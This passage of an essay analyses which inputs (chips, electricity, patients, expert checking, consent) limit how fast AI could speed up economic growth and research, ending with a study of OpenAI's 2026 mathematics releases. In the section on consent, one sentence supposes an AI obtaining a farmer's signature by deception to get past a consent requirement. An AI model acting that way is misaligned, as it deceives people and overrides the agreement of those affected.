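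It is also unclear who would want so much output. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a new car every other day. Another replied that countries in an arms race, or rulers with grand projects, have no natural limit to how much they want. Binder thinks competition would push companies and countries to reinvest most of what they make. This is plausible for rival states, but it makes the speed of the explosion depend on politics as well as production. A richer world could instead prefer to consume more and grow more slowly.

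### How far each input can yield

| Input | Using less or switching | Making more | What remains scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and robots | Better algorithms, simpler machines | Factories can multiply them | Construction time, a few precise parts |
| Laboratories | Better-chosen experiments, simulation | Robots can build and run them | Slow experiments, willing patients |
| Electricity | More efficient chips, flexible use | Solar and nuclear power can expand greatly | Grid connections at first, land later |
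| Minerals | Aluminium in place of copper | Poorer ores, at rising cost | Cheap oil |
| Land | Taller buildings, less crowded sites | Hardly possible | Particular places |
| Biological time | Early measurements, faster organisms | Impossible | Long follow-up in people |
| Human consent | Plans that affect fewer people | Only if people choose to give it | Agreement where interests conflict |

Adding laboratories does not make a slow organism respond sooner, but researchers can sometimes study an organism that responds faster. A study of ageing takes a few weeks in worms, two or three years in mice and decades in people. The faster results may be less valid for people, because a treatment that lengthens a worm's life may do nothing for a person. Using an early sign of ageing in people would avoid that problem, but long studies, or good records from past ones, would first have to confirm the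 sign.

Land is plentiful for the first few doublings, except in particular places, such as next to a certain substation or harbour. A data centre can get around this by moving to a desert, but a hospital has to be near its patients.

Consent differs from both because people can change their minds overnight. AI can help planners offer better terms or avoid the need to ask, such as by putting generators beside a factory so that no power line has to cross a farm. Builders can also go elsewhere. If one state or country bans the robots, Binder expects another to welcome them for the profits. His argument is persuasive for factories that can export their products, but much weaker for a drug trial or a power grid, which needs the agreement of the people it affects. If an AI got the farmer's signature by deception, it would get past the requirement without the farmer's consent.

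### What each side has to show

Binder concludes that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen. If robots can do everything, his tables make growth of a few percent a year hard to defend. But the tables contain no evidence about whether or when robots will be able to do everything. In his introduction to Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Vasco Grilo writes that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* also predicts that AI will speed up progress, but its growth forecast is orders of magnitude below those of the explosion's proponents.

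The argument that intelligence can work around its bottlenecks therefore depends on robots that handle unfamiliar work without retraining, and on factories that make most of their own equipment with few people. A factory that assembles robots from purchased gearboxes and chips has only moved the bottleneck to its suppliers. People who make this argument also need to show that the slowest necessary supplier can expand, since an average over 400 industries can hide that supplier's limits.

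Anyone who expects the bottlenecks to persist has to name the input that will remain scarce and estimate how fast its supply could grow if companies badly wanted more. An elasticity estimated from a few years of ordinary price changes is not enough, because it leaves out how companies would redesign their work in a severe and lasting shortage. The case is easiest to make for patients' time and for permission that people contest, and hardest for anything a factory can produce.

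Robot production will provide an early test. If it keeps doubling every three years, output in late 2029 will be twice what it is now, but if it has begun to double every year, output will be eight times as large.

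## How to find the binding input in a given field

A drug company gains very little from faster chemistry if its trials are short of patients, and so does a data centre from more chips if it lacks electrical transformers. The procedure below helps identify which input is limiting progress. It combines the models of research from earlier sections with methods economists use to find what limits growth in a poor country.

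1. Name the outcome precisely enough to measure it.
2. List every step needed to reach it, including waiting.
3. Mark the steps that AI can do more cheaply than people, counting the cost of checking.
4. Test which remaining input would raise the outcome most if there were more of it.
5. Relieve that shortage and start again, because another input will then bind.

The binding input can depend on the outcome chosen. Jones designed his model to apply to the structure of one protein, a drug for one cancer or the length of people's lives. Computing power might limit work on the protein, while patient trials might limit work on the drug. Longevity depends on many organs at once, so a cure for one disease leaves people exposed to the others.

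Jones also lists the steps of an economics study that uses confidential US government records. The table condenses his list and adds invented durations and costs.

| Step | Months | Share of cost | Can AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question and a method | 3 | 20% | Yes |
| Obtain the Census Bureau's approval | 8 | 2% | Hardly |
| Learn the data and write the code | 8 | 55% | Yes |
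| Check the results and write them up | 4 | 22% | Yes |
| Complete the disclosure process | 1 | 1% | Hardly |

Suppose AI did all the thinking, coding and writing instantly and for free. Approval and disclosure would still take 9 of the original 24 months, though they account for only 3 percent of the original cost. Jones's cap, calculated from costs at θ = −1, would let progress be about 1,100 times as fast, but each study could finish only 2.7 times as fast. Economists could run many studies at once, but if the Bureau can handle 100 applications a year, they will finish at most 100 studies a year. Consent and waiting time can therefore be binding inputs even when their share of the cost is zero.

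Judging what AI can do requires knowing its cost as well as its test score. Jones compares the AI's correct output per dollar with a person's. Suppose an AI attempt costs $2 and is right 20 percent of the time, while a person solves the problem for $50. The AI then costs $10 per correct answer, making it five times as cost-effective as the person. But if checking each attempt costs $15, the AI's cost per correct answer rises to $85, and the person is cheaper.

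Test scores also usually average over many questions, so strong answers make up for weak ones, but strength in one part of a building's design doesn't make up for a weakness elsewhere that could cause a collapse. A more useful test follows the steps of the work. PaperBench, which Jones describes, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that graders can mark separately. The best AI system managed 21 percent of them in 2025. That score is long out of date, but the method would suit other fields.

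### What costs, prices and queues reveal

Cost shares are the easiest evidence to collect. Cunningham and colleagues show that Jones's result for machines holds for every input if a laboratory minimizes its costs and doubling all its inputs doubles its research effort. Under these conditions, a 1 percent increase in an input that accounts for 60 percent of the budget raises research effort twelve times as much as a 1 percent increase in an input that accounts for 5 percent.

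A laboratory that budgets well gets the same value from the last dollar it spends on each input, since otherwise it would move the money. A manager therefore cannot use its cost shares to decide where to spend the next dollar. If the laboratory budgets badly, the shares reflect only what its managers believe about each input. In either case, the shares leave out any input the laboratory cannot buy.

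Prices can help identify the binding input, because it is usually scarce and expensive, as Harvard's Growth Lab explains. Hausmann and colleagues used this test to distinguish Brazil from El Salvador. In the 1990s, both countries saved and invested little, and their workers had few years of schooling.

| | Brazil | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|
| Investment as a share of GDP, 1990s | 20.8% | 17.4% |
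| Banks' net interest margin | 11.5% | 3.7% |
| Foreign borrowing | Close to its limit | Plenty of room for more |
| Financial return on schooling | Among the highest in Latin America | Below the regional average |

Brazilian borrowers paid very high interest rates and still wanted more money, so a lack of savings held the country back. El Salvador lacked profitable investments, since its banks had more money than local firms wanted to borrow and lent some of it in neighbouring countries. Remittances from Salvadorans abroad rose dramatically, but domestic saving fell by almost as much and total investment hardly changed, which also suggests that El Salvador wasn't short of savings.

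A high price can mislead, because a supplier with few competitors may hold back production to keep it high. An input can also be in short supply when its price is low, as when TSMC charges less for advanced wafers than some customers would pay.

Queues then become the better sign of the binding input, especially when expensive capacity sits idle while its owners wait. If finished chips sit in a building without electricity, the grid connection is the binding input. But people join some queues speculatively, as data-centre developers did in Texas, where a place cost them little. An empty queue may mean that applicants have given up. Some capacity is also idle by design, such as power stations that run only on the hottest days.

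Evidence of a shortage is more convincing when people pay heavily to avoid it. A developer who buys dozens of small gas engines because the grid connection would take years evidently values the connection at more than the extra cost of the engines.

### Time, past breakthroughs and direct questions

To find what limits a project's completion date, a planner can draw each step with an arrow to every step that depends on it. The chain of dependent steps that takes the longest determines the earliest possible completion date.

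Suppose a gas power plant needs 18 months for permits and then 12 months for foundations, while its turbine takes 60 months to arrive. Installation takes another 6 months once both are ready, so the plant opens after 66 months. Halving the permit time would save nothing. If the turbine arrived after 20 months instead of 60, the plant would open after 36 months. That saves 30 months rather than 40, because permits and foundations still take 30 months. The plant would then open sooner only if permits, foundations or installation took less time.

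This method can exaggerate a delay if the order of the steps is only a habit. A builder might, for example, start the foundations before the last permit arrives. The method also gives little information about an industry's total output, since many plants can wait for their turbines at the same time.

Past speedups offer another kind of test. If one step became much faster and the field hardly sped up, that step was probably not the main limit. In Jones's example, inverting a matrix went from taking a lifetime to taking a minute. For a working life of 80,000 hours, that is nearly a five-million-fold improvement, but economics has clearly not advanced at anything like that rate.

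The test can rule out one input as the binding one, but it doesn't identify which input is. It is also weak evidence of a ceiling when the step was only a small part of the work, as the earlier calculation for θ = 0 showed. The benefits may also take decades to appear, or appear somewhere unexpected. When economists did arithmetic by hand, nobody planned a study with millions of records, so comparing how fast they finish the old kind of study misses much of what computers added.

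The most direct approach is to ask what more of each input would do. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, twice the compute and the same researchers, and twice as much of both. The last answer shows whether doubling both inputs doubles progress or some of the extra work is wasted. Given that, the other two answers determine σ and the weight of each input.

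The table shows the answers that accurate managers would give if compute had four times the weight of researchers in the two-input formula. The last column adds a question about having ten times as many researchers.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice both | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% more progress | 67% | 100% | 22% |
| 1 | 15% | 74% | 100% | 58% |

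Compute is clearly the binding input in both rows, but the answers about doubling differ too little between the rows for a manager's guess to reveal σ. Asking about a tenfold increase would separate the two cases better, although few managers have seen one. The survey therefore works well for finding the binding input but poorly for predicting what happens when AI labour becomes a hundred times as abundant.

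Managers may also base their answers on the next six months, before their teams could reorganise around the new resources. A randomised experiment would be more reliable, but a short one would also end before teams could reorganise. A company that doubles its own compute also learns little about what would happen if every company tried to do the same and bid up the price.

### Lessons from growth diagnostics

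Hausmann and colleagues arrange their questions as a tree. They first ask whether investment is low because returns are poor, because investors cannot keep the returns, or because finance is expensive, and then look for the cause within the branch that applies. A similar tree for a research field could start with whether too few projects begin, too many fail, or successful ones take too long.

Removing the largest distortion may achieve little. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, yet abolishing the tax would do almost nothing if firms have no investments worth borrowing for. Similarly, speeding up the slowest permit in an industry may help little if only a few projects need it.

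Relieving one problem can also make another worse. If a tariff protects makers of finished goods, lowering the tariff on their materials encourages them to make more goods that the country would be better off importing. The harm could exceed the gain from cheaper materials. AI coding tools pose a similar risk, because faults in unreviewed code could do more damage than the time saved is worth.

The Dominican Republic shows why the search has to start again after a success. After modest reforms, its economy grew very fast for more than a decade, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues conclude that growth had raised the marginal value of sound institutions, which mattered less when the economy was smaller.

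It is also easy to measure the wrong thing. Santos and Hani report in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010. Yet in six of ten countries in one study, half or more of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help. In Ghana, schooling expanded greatly while income per person stagnated. Skills might still have been scarce there, because years in school are a poor measure of skill, just as lines of code are a poor measure of useful software.

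In practice the method often fails to set priorities. In *Constraints to growth*, Mercer-Blackman complains that analysts can show almost any problem to be a major constraint in some context. Comparing the candidates helps, as Santos and Hani recommend, because a long list of real problems does not show which one matters most. Judgement still plays a large part, and in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) call their guide a "mindbook" rather than a step-by-step manual.

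For AI, the greater weakness of these tests is that they identify only the input that binds now. *Diagnostics for industrialisation* (2022) recommends combining growth diagnostics with more forward-looking methods. A laboratory that is short of programmers today should also ask which input would bind if it had unlimited programmers.

### Estimating how far a field could speed up

Jones's cap gives a rough answer to that question. The table applies it to three invented fields at θ = −1. The last column assumes that nobody can buy more of the scarce inputs, which removes the gain from reallocating the budget.

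| Share of spending that cannot improve | Cap if the field can buy more scarce inputs | Cap if their supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 times as fast | 20 times |
| 40% | 6.25 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 1.23 times | 1.11 times |

In the third field, even perfect AI would make little difference, and money would be better spent making the remaining 90 percent cheaper. This result is robust, since the cap would rise only to 1.38 if the true share were 85 percent. In the first field, a true share of 10 percent instead of 5 would reduce the cap from 400 to 100. An overlooked input therefore matters most in fields that seem to consist almost entirely of thought.

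### Mathematics

If intelligence alone could transform any field, it should be mathematics. Mathematicians don't need to grow cells or recruit patients, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

In October 2025, it was already hard to tell what AI had achieved. OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had instead found published solutions that the list's maintainer had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems set by experts, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

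Formal checking then began to ease that shortage. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from Axiom that has in some cases solved an open problem with a complete, machine-checked proof in about 24 hours. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

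The $200 probably leaves out attempts at problems the model could not solve, but it is still very little for a research result. Reading the results cost far more, since the paper is nearly 250 pages long and $200 pays for only a few hours of a mathematician's time. Scientific American reports that experts who read it found that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without properly citing them. Lean cannot detect this problem, because it checks only whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not who had the idea first.

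In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have smooth solutions. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that the motion can break down in finite time. The model took about 88 hours to find the argument and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Formal checking therefore took about a sixth of the total time. Two mathematicians working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which it denies.

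The largest test came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and each result used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

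About 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's AI mathematics papers have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026). An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*).

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in an argument they all relied on, and revised 14 others. Together, these are 2.4 percent of the manuscripts. That is a minimum for the error rate, because nobody has reported how many manuscripts experts have read closely. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

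Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Mint and Fakti.bg credit OpenAI. If OpenAI found it, the company could have checked more before publishing. If outsiders did, that shows they can catch at least some mistakes quickly.

If an expert needs two weeks to check one manuscript, checking the 58 percent of the 722 manuscripts that lack a Lean proof would take one person about 19 years of full-time work. At three hours per manuscript, one copy of the model would have needed about three months to produce all 722. A thousand mathematicians could share the checking and finish within a week, but only a few people may understand any one of the problems well enough to judge the solution.

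Checking therefore probably limits how quickly mathematicians can accept AI's results, although AI could do much of the checking itself. If it can formalise a Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, it may soon be able to formalise most of the other proofs. It is not clear why OpenAI did not do this before publishing, but one likely reason is that Lean's library still lacks many definitions used in specialised fields. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, which is usually much quicker than checking the whole proof.

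Understanding may remain scarce for longer. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he had seen cited other authors better. A correct proof that nobody understands can still settle a question, but it gives mathematicians fewer new methods for solving others. OpenAI has promised clearer explanations in later releases.

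The evidence on the choice of problems is weaker. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model chose them itself. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, AI can supply plenty of questions, and the scarce input is judgement about which answers matter. Nobody has yet tested whether AI can make that judgement well.

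Intelligence is also still the binding input for much of mathematics. If each of the 372 groups solves one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded on about 9 percent. The true rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant, but the company says thousands of problems remain unsolved. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too. The list would help show which kinds of problem still need a better model, and which ones outsiders could solve with methods the model missed.

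An estimate from spending alone would miss most of the work of checking and absorbing results. Journals rarely pay mathematicians to review papers, so checking has a cost share close to zero. If equipment and administration made up 5 percent of spending and could not improve, the cap at θ = −1 would be 400. If checking and absorbing other people's results is really worth another 20 percent, and AI cannot help with it, the cap falls to 16. Mathematicians can also refuse to do this work. The Association for Human Mathematics has asked them to stop collaborating with OpenAI, and if many agreed, checking would become scarcer without any change in its price.

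### Five fields compared

The table applies the tests to mathematics and four fields from earlier sections. The verdicts are for late 2026 and could change quickly, especially in the first three fields.

| Field and outcome | Likely binding input | Main evidence | Confidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: results that experts accept and use | Expert time to check and understand; better AI for the hardest problems | More than half of OpenAI's main results lack a Lean proof, and experts struggle to read some papers | Medium | Nearly all new results arrive with formal proofs and clear explanations |
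| Software: useful programs in use | Human work after coding, or demand | AI raised commits by about 180% but releases by only 30% | High that coding is not the main limit, low on what is | More reviewers and testers raise releases, or fail to |
| AI research: more capable models | Compute for experiments | Laboratories spend heavily on it, but estimates of σ conflict | Low | Managers or experiments show that extra researchers help as much as extra compute |
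| Drug development: approved drugs that work | Valid tests and evidence from patients | About 88% of candidates fail in trials, and follow-up can take a year or more | High | An early measurement reliably predicts long-term benefit |
| Power-plant construction: new gas plants in operation | Turbines, then grid connections and permits | Suppliers are taking reservations for 2031 | Medium | Turbines become available while finished plants wait for connection |

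The conclusion about drug development is the best supported because different tests give the same result. The longest sequence of steps includes human trials, and much easier access to protein structures did not make drugs cheaper.

In software, the queue of unreviewed changes points to a shortage of reviewers, but the flat use of new applications suggests weak demand. A company could learn more by giving some teams extra reviewers, comparing their releases with other teams', and checking whether customers use the additional features.

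The conclusion about which input is binding is least reliable for AI research. AI companies could make it more reliable by varying the compute and AI labour they give to each team, but none has published the results of such an experiment or its managers' answers to the questions about doubling.

For power plants, the binding input depends on what each developer has already secured. AI could help any of them with paperwork, but only a developer who already has a turbine and is waiting for a permit or a grid connection might open a plant sooner as a result.
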